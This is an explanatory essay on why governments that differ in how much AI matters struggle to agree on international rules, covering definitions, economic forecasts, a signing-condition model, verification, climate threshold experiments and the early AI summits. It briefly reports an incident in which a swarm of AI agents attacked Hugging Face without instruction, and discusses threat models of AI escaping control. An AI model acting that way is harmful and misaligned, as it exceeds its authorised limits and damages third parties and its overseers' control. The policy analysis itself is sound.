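# Why countries that disagree about how much AI matters struggle to agree on rules for it

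## The competing assessments of AI and the kinds of rules states can share

International alignment on artificial intelligence (AI) means that governments adopt matching or compatible rules on the technology, whether by treaty, through shared standards or by passing similar laws at home. (In computer science, "alignment" usually means the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions.) Most governments say they want some coordination. Since 2023 they have met at a series of AI summits, signed declarations and founded new bodies, but most of what they have agreed on is voluntary.

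Countries struggle to agree on rules for AI partly because they do not share a view of what they are regulating. A finance ministry in one country may expect AI to add about a percentage point to national output over ten years, while a defense ministry elsewhere plans for a technology that will decide wars. Each relies on an assessment of significance, a judgment of how much, how fast and in what direction AI will change the country's economy, security and society.

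### What the word covers

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. She argues that it was a marketing term from the start and has never named a coherent set of technologies. People now apply it to programs that predict the shape of a protein, play Go, translate documents, recommend videos or match photographs of a face, and also to large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether or not the term began as marketing, its breadth causes problems for negotiators. A delegation thinking of face recognition and a delegation thinking of ChatGPT can approve the same sentence about "AI" and expect quite different rules to follow from it.

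Researchers typically say "machine learning" for techniques that infer patterns from large sets of data. Policy documents often call the same techniques "AI". The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that this label brings superhuman machines to mind when the actual technology may be a narrow and fallible algorithm. Academic papers can be just as imprecise. *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) cites a review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, most of which never specify the system they studied.

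Official bodies have tried to settle the matter by defining AI. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives", and adds that the system infers from its input how to generate its outputs. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces this change through to the panel's report of July 2026 and objects that the definitions increasingly leave out the people who design the systems. A law can still name those people in another clause, as the EU's does when it puts duties on "providers", but a scientific report that governments use as a reference has no such clause.

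Terms for the most capable systems are looser still. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and some writers prefer to define it economically, as a single system that can do every economically valuable task. Until September 2026, superintelligence meant AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. That month, President Trump proposed to the UN General Assembly that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" as the name for frontier AI, and the US administration now uses the term for AI in general.

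Drafters can deal with most of this. They can define terms in the text itself, or specify which systems it covers by their use or by the computing power used to train them.

### The disagreement over speed and scale

In Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (May 2026), Sarosh Nagar argues that a good definition of AI would not settle the larger disagreement over what kind of technology it is, and especially over how quickly and how much it might change things. Confusion over what the term means is real, in Nagar's view, but secondary. Most countries call for some form of coordination on AI, yet the commitments from the summit in India are voluntary and enforcement of the earlier ones from Seoul has been shaky. The usual explanation is that countries have different interests and values. Nagar accepts that these matter but thinks most writing on the subject underrates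 "epistemics", meaning what people believe about AI and on what grounds. The article contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects a modest effect over decades, with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects AI to transform nearly every sector in a very short time.

The argument is plausible because a government deciding whether to sign a rule weighs the protection it would gain against what it would give up, and two governments with identical interests will reach different conclusions if they disagree about what AI will become. But Acemoglu is an economist and Amodei is an executive, so their disagreement only illustrates views a state could hold. Establishing what particular states believe requires separate evidence.

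Some evidence also points to agreement where Nagar's thesis would predict little. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes rival blocs without shared standards, priorities or even "a common definition of winning", but finds that the major powers are beginning to agree on the narrow question of catastrophic risk. So two governments may disagree about AI's overall importance and still fear the same specific risk. Only the cases can show how far beliefs, as opposed to interests, decide the outcome.

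### What experts expect, and what they recommend

Acemoglu's estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a paper of 2024 that treats the economy as a collection of tasks. AI lowers the cost of some tasks, either by automating them or by helping the people who do them. A version of a result in economics called Hulten's theorem then gives the effect on the economy as a whole:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

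If AI affects, for example, 5 percent of tasks by value and makes them 13 percent cheaper, total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital that go into it) rises by 0.65 percent. Acemoglu's own inputs give a gain of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, which he calls "nontrivial but modest" and suspects is too high. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the corresponding gain in gross domestic product at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade. A government that planned on these numbers would see little reason to accept expensive restraints on AI or to fear a rival's lead in it.

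The estimate is only as accurate as its two inputs, which date from 2024 or earlier. Amodei (2026) observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026, models that could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier were writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the share of tasks rises similarly in other kinds of work, the estimate rises in proportion.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow economic change, but for a different reason. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Electric power took nearly forty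 years after Edison's first central generating station to have a visible effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the organization of work around it. A program can teach itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. A sudden leap in methods therefore need not produce one in the economy. AGI in the economic sense also keeps moving further away, because once machines do a task, its price falls and people move on to work that machines do not yet do.

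Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licensing or bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). They argue that the know-how is already widespread and that concentrating AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. This matters for international rules because the two policies conflict. Open release helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it would be reckless if the next release might be an uncontrollable superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a compromise between the camps will work. They still list measures that should help whichever camp is right, including transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more international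 cooperation.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which criticizes the view of AI as normal technology, predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that the resulting systems will make speed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The two papers disagree on whether a much more capable system would find ways around slow institutions or would have to wait for them.

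The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI's economic effects are slow, citing average growth and unemployment below five percent, but he does not share their calm about its dangers. In their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. Slow diffusion therefore does not protect against misuse. Their case on misuse has to rest on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, which is a separate and, I think, much less settled question.

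By November 2026 the normal-technology view had shifted somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They still claim that human and organizational change will set the pace. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier systems produced. A government can therefore hold the normal-technology view without expecting AI to stall.

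Amodei's forecast concerns "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. In January he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further, and recommended limited rules while evidence accumulated. In June he still spoke of a year or two, but wanted binding tests modeled on those in aviation, with power to block a release. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the growth of capabilities. It proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

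Between January and June, Amodei's timetable for AI barely changed, but he proposed much stricter rules because he had come to regard the risks as demonstrated. Policy depends on beliefs about harm as well as beliefs about the speed of change. By September he also thought that AI was speeding up its own development, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and would be subject to the rules he proposes, which is a reason to read his forecasts and proposals with some care.

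### Danger, prize and ordinary technology

People who call AI "transformative" also disagree among themselves. Some see it as a danger and think the development of advanced systems needs rules because they could cause severe or irreversible harm. Others see it as a prize that will give the leading country a lasting advantage. Both groups expect a great deal of AI, unlike those who see it as an ordinary technology, a set of tools whose effects spread slowly and which governments can regulate use by use.

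Trump stated the prize view plainly in his UN speech: "Whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). This emphasis predates the speech. Fuelle and Lang, in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, place a general turn toward winning a "global AI race" at the start of 2025.

A government can see AI as both a danger and a prize, because a technology strong enough to give one country a decisive lead is also strong enough to do great damage. Amodei takes both views in his June essay. He calls for legally binding safety tests, and he also predicts that AI will become the dominant source of military and economic power, so that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. He therefore proposes a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies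 them to adversaries. The Toda Peace Institute replied that a biological weapon designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that rules which leave out much of the world will struggle to achieve either verification (checking that other states keep to an agreement) or legitimacy. A government that holds both views faces the same tension, because its fear of the technology is a reason to include rivals in the rules, while its fear of those rivals is a reason to exclude them.

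Countries that cannot build frontier models also have a different view of what winning in AI means. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting such models to their governments and economies. This is close to the normal-technology view, since Narayanan and Kapoor also think a country's power depends on how well it spreads an innovation. A minister who talks about an AI race may mean only that hospitals and tax offices should start using AI.

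### The forms that shared rules take

A treaty binds the states that ratify it and can provide for verification. There are few treaties on AI. One is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Voluntary declarations are much more common because they are quick to negotiate and carry no penalty. Both states and companies make them. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, which Trump also signed. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

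Technical standards attract less attention. Specialists write them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization to specify in detail, for example, how to test a system or document its risks. Standards are voluntary until a law or contract requires them, but then they may constrain a company more than a declaration signed by presidents.

Countries can also align their rules without signing an agreement, by passing similar laws. California, New York and Illinois have done this on a smaller scale, each passing a transparency law for AI developers. Similar laws across countries spare companies from conflicting requirements. They also leave each legislature free to change its mind, which makes the approach attractive but also weakens it.

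These forms overlap in practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the likely result as a "regime complex", in which several institutions have related tasks and no single one is in charge. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, prefers this to a global AI agency, arguing that the problems AI poses differ too much across fields for one organization to handle. Some forms also require more prior agreement than others. Two governments that disagree about how much AI matters can still adopt the same test for whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but they could hardly sign a treaty to limit the training of new models unless it offered something else to the government that doubts AI's importance.

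### How to tell what a government believes

Governments rarely publish an assessment of how much AI matters, so observers have to infer one, starting with national strategies. dWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?* reports that the Dutch strategy of July 2026 describes AI as "fundamentally reshaping the geopolitical landscape" and treats dependence on non-European providers as a security weakness. The Dutch government therefore rates AI's importance highly, and dependence is a central worry.

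Readers can check such language against government budgets. Heavy spending on domestic chips and data centers suggests that a government sees AI as an opportunity, while funding for laboratories that test models for dangerous abilities suggests that it sees AI as a danger. The points that negotiators refuse to concede are also informative, as is the ministry a government sends, since a trade ministry and a defense ministry will bring different questions to the same meeting. Agency names can also give a hint, as when the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

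None of these signs is conclusive. American export controls on advanced chips, for example, fit the prize view and the danger view equally well, since they could be meant to protect a lead or to limit who can build dangerous systems.

A country also has no single view of AI, since views differ among its officials and change over time. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order that, in Amodei's reading, moved incrementally toward a greater role for government in AI. In September the president spoke at the UN about winning, and a week later he endorsed the companies' plan to police themselves. U.S. state legislators had introduced some 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone.

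Official statements can also be tactical. A country that is behind may stress the danger of AI in the hope of slowing the leader, and a leader may play down the danger to avoid obligations. Middle powers have reasons to stay vague. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) examines strategic ambiguity among "technological swing states" caught between the United States and China. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as giving up export sales or letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory, are therefore better evidence of what a government believes than its statements at a summit.

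## How a difference in assessment gets in the way of an agreement

A signing condition expresses in symbols how a government weighs the protection it expects from a rule against the price. A state signs if

p × r × L > c + d × V

The left side is the protection the rule offers, which is the state's estimate of the chance of severe harm without the rule (p), multiplied by the share of that risk the rule removes (r) and the loss if the harm occurred (L). The right side is the cost of compliance (c) plus the chance that the state loses the lead in AI because of the rule (d) multiplied by the value it puts on leading (V). The condition is only an illustration. No government publishes such figures, and the ones below are invented, in arbitrary units.

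### Three states and one rule

Suppose a proposed rule would remove a fifth of the risk of a loss of 1,000, and complying with it would cost 2. These numbers are the same for every state.

State A sees AI as a danger. It puts the chance of severe harm at 5 percent, so the rule is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10 to it. It values leading at 50 and sees a 5 percent chance of losing the lead, which brings its expected loss from signing to 4.5. The rule is worth more to State A than that loss, so it signs.

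State B sees AI as a set of ordinary tools. It puts the chance of severe harm at 0.1 percent, so the rule is worth only 0.2 to it. B places no value on leading in AI, so its only cost is compliance, at 2. It refuses, but compensation of just over 1.8, in money or perhaps in technical help, would persuade it to agree.

State C agrees with A about the risk, so the rule is worth 10 to it as well. But it values leading at 200 and sees a 10 percent chance that the rule would lose it the lead, which brings its expected loss from the rule to 22. It therefore refuses, and would need to be offered more than 12 to agree.

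| | A: danger | B: ordinary tools | C: danger and prize | C with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of severe harm (p) | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of losing the lead (d) | 5% | any | 10% | 2% |
| Value of leading (V) | 50 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Protection (p × r × L) | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Price (c + d × V) | 4.5 | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Decision | signs | refuses | refuses | signs |

A state convinced of AI's importance can therefore be harder to bring in than a skeptic. State A gains 5.5 if the agreement goes through, so it could pay B to join and still come out ahead, but paying C enough to join would cost A more than it gains. Such payments have some precedent in climate diplomacy. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) notes that some countries have used bilateral deals to prompt action by less motivated ones.

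Persuasion could replace payment. B would sign without payment if it believed the chance of severe harm was above 1 percent, and C would sign if its estimate rose from 5 percent to more than 11 percent. C's estimate would have to rise by a smaller proportion than B's, but evidence that AI is powerful enough to do so much harm may also convince C that leading is worth more than 200.

The example treats r as fixed, although a rule removes less risk when an important country stays out. State A signs only if the rule removes more than 9 percent of the risk. If C's refusal lowered that share to 9 percent or less, A would drop out too, even though its view of AI hadn't changed.

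*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for real negotiations, treating the most important nations as rational actors with quantifiable beliefs about AI's risks, its benefits and their own chances of developing advanced AI first. It then assumes that the signatories regard the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, because states willing to negotiate limits would probably think so. This assumption may be reasonable for designing an agreement, but it leaves out state B and treats much of the disagreement as already resolved.

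### Can a state believe in the prize and not in the danger?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar formal model. Two superpowers each choose whether to pause the development of superintelligence or race for it, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and, above all, how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be. When they expect enough harm, both pause out of self-interest. When they expect little, both race, especially if they are nearly level. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. The less the winner gains, the less the states need to fear a loss of control before they will pause. A smaller V has the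 same effect in the signing condition.

The cost that matters in this model is the one states perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories and polls in which majorities of Americans supported restrictions. This evidence is more about researchers and the public than about the officials who would negotiate a treaty, and it does not show that those officials now value winning less.

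*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) raises a deeper objection to state C's position: the beliefs that justify a race also make it extremely dangerous. A state has reason to race for superintelligence if the first to build it gains a decisive military advantage. But a system that gave such an advantage would have to undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent, so that side would have a reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. And the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities rose extremely fast, which is when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. The paper adds that whoever controlled such a system could overwhelm democratic checks at home. So a state that believes in a very large V should also believe in a larger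 p. The paper concludes that informed states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to.

The argument holds against a state that wants superintelligence for military dominance, but governments also have more modest reasons to want to lead in AI. They may expect higher exports, better intelligence services and more influence over technical standards, none of which requires a machine that could defeat a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage, which they describe as the dominant American aim at the time. A state with that aim can fear a serious accident and still refuse the rule. It would also keep most of the gains from leading but bear only part of the harm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out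 that developers get the benefits of greater capabilities while everyone bears the catastrophic risks.

### What verification can change

State C could sign without changing its view of AI. If inspectors could assure it that no rival was secretly pulling ahead, the chance of losing its lead, d, might fall from 10 percent to 2 percent. C's expected loss from the rule would then be 2 + 0.02 × 200 = 6, less than the 10 it gains in protection, so it would sign. With these numbers, any verification that brought d below 4 percent would be enough. Verification would not change State B's decision, because B has no lead it wants to protect.

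Inspections cost something, however, and C's margin is only 4. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) works out how such costs limit an agreement between two rivals considering a pause in frontier development. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time. If the other country does find out in time, it resumes its own program, and the cheat gets only 1.0, as in an open race. With these payoffs, cheating is no better than complying once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent.

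The pause becomes harder to enforce over time because computing power keeps accumulating. A secret program would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader at the start, but less than six months two years later. Monitoring has to become more intensive to detect such a program, and after month 18.9 it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement viable until month 31.8. These dates are artificial, since Gan had no evidence on which to base the national payoffs, but the reason for the time limit doesn't depend on them. Because a secret program could catch up faster as the pause goes on, a rule that is safe to sign this year may be unsafe to keep in three years, even if neither side has cheated.

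Inspection can do harm that is hard to express in money. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) observes that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once others know about it, whereas explosives in a magazine are just as useful after inspectors have counted them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's model of inspection has applied largely to regional powers, and great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked for cases in which major powers had held back from developing a powerful weapon when they had no substitute for it, and found no clear example. If governments see frontier AI as a weapon of that kind, state C's refusal fits the historical record.

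Detection is also of little use if it comes too late. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether even a short period of large-scale cheating could bring a decisive advantage before anyone responded. If key states believed this, agreements that relied on verification alone would become "unstable and dangerous", and rules built into the chips might work better. A state's confidence in an inspection regime therefore depends on its assessment of AI, particularly how fast it thinks a lead could become decisive.

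### Disagreements outside the formula

The signing condition applies only when all states are considering the same rule, but their assessments often lead them to want different ones. A government that fears advanced systems will want controls on how companies train and release them, while one that sees AI as an ordinary tool will want rules for the hospitals, banks and employers that use it. The second government may see little point in inspecting a model that has harmed nobody. The choice between these rules also affects how much international agreement countries need. Emery-Xu and colleagues think national standards can work well for deploying AI, but expect them to fail for developing it when countries are racing each other.

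Countries agree more about aims than about mechanisms. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge, compared forums as different as NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Its researchers expected fragmentation but found that the forums converged on priorities such as algorithmic accountability, data protection and help for workers, though they disagreed about mechanisms. This convergence is encouraging, but a government can endorse data protection as a goal while giving up almost nothing, and most of c and d depends on the mechanism.

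Two states may also accept the same rule in principle and disagree about when to adopt it. Regulators of any new technology face what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma: if they act early they may regulate the wrong thing, and if they act late the technology may already be in the hands of people who resist control. A government that expects slow change can wait for better information, while one that expects rapid change may think that waiting amounts to a refusal. (Duties that begin only on an agreed trigger are one possible compromise.)

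In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think that substantial international rules may come only in response to a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than coordination. The policy writer Leicht goes further in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, calling meaningful governance in advance "nearly impossible" and arguing that policy work should concentrate on how countries react after transformative AI arrives. Both forecasts may be right, but planning to react afterwards assumes that countries can recover from the first crisis, and governments that see AI as a danger doubt that they can.

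The condition also assumes that each state has a single set of beliefs, but a digital ministry may worry about c, a defense ministry about V and a science ministry about p, and the state's position depends on which of them is in charge. Chatham House reports that states "disagree radically" about how important AI will be, and so differ in the budgets they provide and the trade-offs they will consider. It also finds that people in the diplomatic channels that would have to negotiate an agreement are still largely unaware of AI's implications. A country that considers AI a minor technical matter is likely to send officials with no authority to bargain over security or trade, even if their counterparts have come to do so.

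Governments struggle to settle these differences with evidence because they do not agree on what counts as evidence. Companies own most of the technical evaluations of their models and have commercial reasons to withhold what they know about capabilities. A country without its own frontier laboratories must estimate the danger largely from foreign firms' reports, and it may reasonably hesitate to accept costly duties on that basis.

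Estimates of who is ahead are also uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Two rivals can therefore both believe they are winning, and if they do, each will think a freeze would make it lose its lead.

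Warnings about AI can be tactical, so a rival that would lose more from a proposed rule than the country proposing it may conclude that the talk of safety hides a bid for advantage. Chinese suspicion of American safety proposals is an example. States with little to lose from a rule also face distrust when they propose it. According to Chatham House, critics of the European Union complain that it over-regulates AI without having "skin in the game", because it has few frontier companies of its own.

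Suspicion of this kind can make a sincere warning counterproductive. The country that hears it distrusts the source, so it does not raise its estimate of the danger. But it does raise its estimate of d, because it now thinks the rule is designed to take away its lead.

### Experiments on an uncertain threshold

States A, B and C each had a definite estimate of the risk. But no one knows how capable AI would have to be to become catastrophic, or whether such a level exists. Climate negotiators are similarly uncertain about how much warming would set off an abrupt and irreversible change, and economists have studied the effects of this kind of uncertainty in laboratory experiments.

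The underlying theory comes from Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by leaving the effort to others, but a known catastrophic threshold can change this. If every other country is doing its share, a country that falls short brings the catastrophe on itself. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement", and the countries only have to coordinate.

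In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the idea on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for a common pool, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

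When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it. In each of the other two, one player gave far less than they had pledged. All ten groups succeeded when the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, the average pool fell from about 151 chips to 77. The students proposed higher targets than before, but 82 percent of them gave less than they had pledged. In the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, with or without an uncertain loss, catastrophe was certain in 16 and at least 80 percent likely in the other four.

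The incentives explain the collapse. An expensive chip cost its buyer 95 cents after the five-cent return. When the threshold lay somewhere in a range of 100 chips, each additional chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. The same chip was worth €1.50 to the group in avoided losses and 50 cents in returns, so the players would have done best together by buying them all. With a range of ten chips, each chip lowered the chance by ten points, which was worth more to the buyer than the chip cost. An individual buyer would break even at a range of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

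In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for this dividing line with five versions of the game, each played by 100 students.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
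| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behavior changed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group.

Countries negotiate repeatedly and may learn more about the threshold as they go. To study this, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round version in groups of six. The threshold could lie anywhere from $0 to $240, but halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made little difference. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, 70 percent of groups contributed at least the expected threshold of $120, compared with 30 percent of groups that received no warning. That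 difference was not statistically significant with ten groups in each condition, but the rise in second-half contributions was.

These results apply to AI only in part. The students all knew there was a threshold and what the odds were, whereas governments disagree about both. The experiments tested shared uncertainty, and disagreement between states could be worse. Nobody in the laboratory could win a prize by holding back, so there was no equivalent of state C. The players' chips were counted together, so one player's shortfall usually did limited damage, whereas a single country or company might build a catastrophic AI system on its own.

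The finding that uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm is also limited, because the students never faced state B's situation, in which the expected loss is too small to justify the effort. With a known threshold, a fair share of 15 chips cost each student €5.25 after returns, well below even the smallest possible loss of €10.

The experiments give a reason to doubt that slightly better forecasts of AI's dangers will produce an agreement, since uncertainty about the threshold had to shrink drastically before anyone's incentives changed. They also suggest why governments might announce ambitious voluntary targets for AI and then miss them. When scientists cannot locate the threshold, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives directly, through trade restrictions on countries that stay out of the agreement or technical standards that become more useful as more countries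 adopt them. They cite the MARPOL treaty, which used such standards to limit oil releases from tankers.

### How experts can give states a shared view

The signing condition takes each state's beliefs as given. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) asked where such beliefs come from in *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Officials often do not know what their country's interests are on complex technical questions, so they ask specialists what causes a problem and what different policies would do about it, and work out their interests from the answers. If specialists in several countries give the same answers, their governments may come to want compatible policies.

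Haas called such a group of specialists an epistemic community. Its members have recognized expertise in a field and share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. They may come from different disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They differ from lobbyists because they would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes. A study of whaling in the same issue distinguishes the scientists who studied whales from the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners.

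Experts need more than correct advice to gain this influence. Haas notes that officials often look for advice only after a crisis or shock makes them realize how little they understand. Officials may also consult experts to justify a decision they have already made or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. Even then, the experts sometimes move policy toward goals that the officials had not intended.

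Nuclear arms control is the best precedent in security policy. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American community of experts played a key role in creating the shared understanding on which the superpowers later based their cooperation. This community was a collection of factions with common ground against various rivals. AI experts may therefore be able to influence governments without agreeing on everything.

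Haas concedes that experts' influence depends strongly on how power is distributed among states. One of the studies he introduces, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that expert agreement mattered only in areas removed from political conflict. Earlier research had found that foreign ministries resisted technical ministries that moved into their areas of responsibility, and that governments became less willing to coordinate as they noticed the political drawbacks. The evidence for the theory is also fairly narrow. Cross observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that most of the research covers groups of scientists and single cases.

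AI researchers as a whole are not yet an epistemic community by Haas's definition. Some expect slow diffusion and others expect recursive self-improvement, which is a disagreement about causes. Many leading experts also work for companies that the rules would affect, so a skeptical government can treat them as lobbyists. Smaller communities may be more realistic, for example among specialists who test whether a model helps people build biological weapons.

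Even a united community of experts would not influence all states equally. State B might sign if experts convinced it that the danger was real. State C already believes this, so it would probably respond more to experts of the kind Adler describes, who could show it how to limit a weapon without falling behind.

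## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments met at four AI summits and published at least one joint text at each. Eighteen countries and the European Union (EU) supported a text at all four, counting the ministers' statement for Seoul. The texts therefore show how the terms acceptable to much the same governments changed over that period. None of the texts is a treaty, and none provides for penalties or verification.

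### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government called the first meeting, held on November 1 and 2, 2023, "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The participants' joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), begins with the benefits of AI and then warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The participants were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also named disinformation and "unintended issues of control", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part, including the United States, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and New Zealand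 joined a year later.

A broad group of countries agreed to this strong warning, but the declaration required very little of them. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to an international report, and to develop their own policies in response, which might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Because a government could sign without changing anything at home, c and d in the signing condition were close to zero, and even a government with a very low estimate of the danger had no reason to refuse.

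More specific work began in a smaller group that did not include China or India. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a session at Bletchley Park between the leaders of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on May 21 and 22, 2024. They kept safety on the agenda and added talks on innovation and on sharing the benefits of AI, as they had announced in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the summit's texts. The ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley Park issued the leaders' declaration, which covered risk only in general terms.

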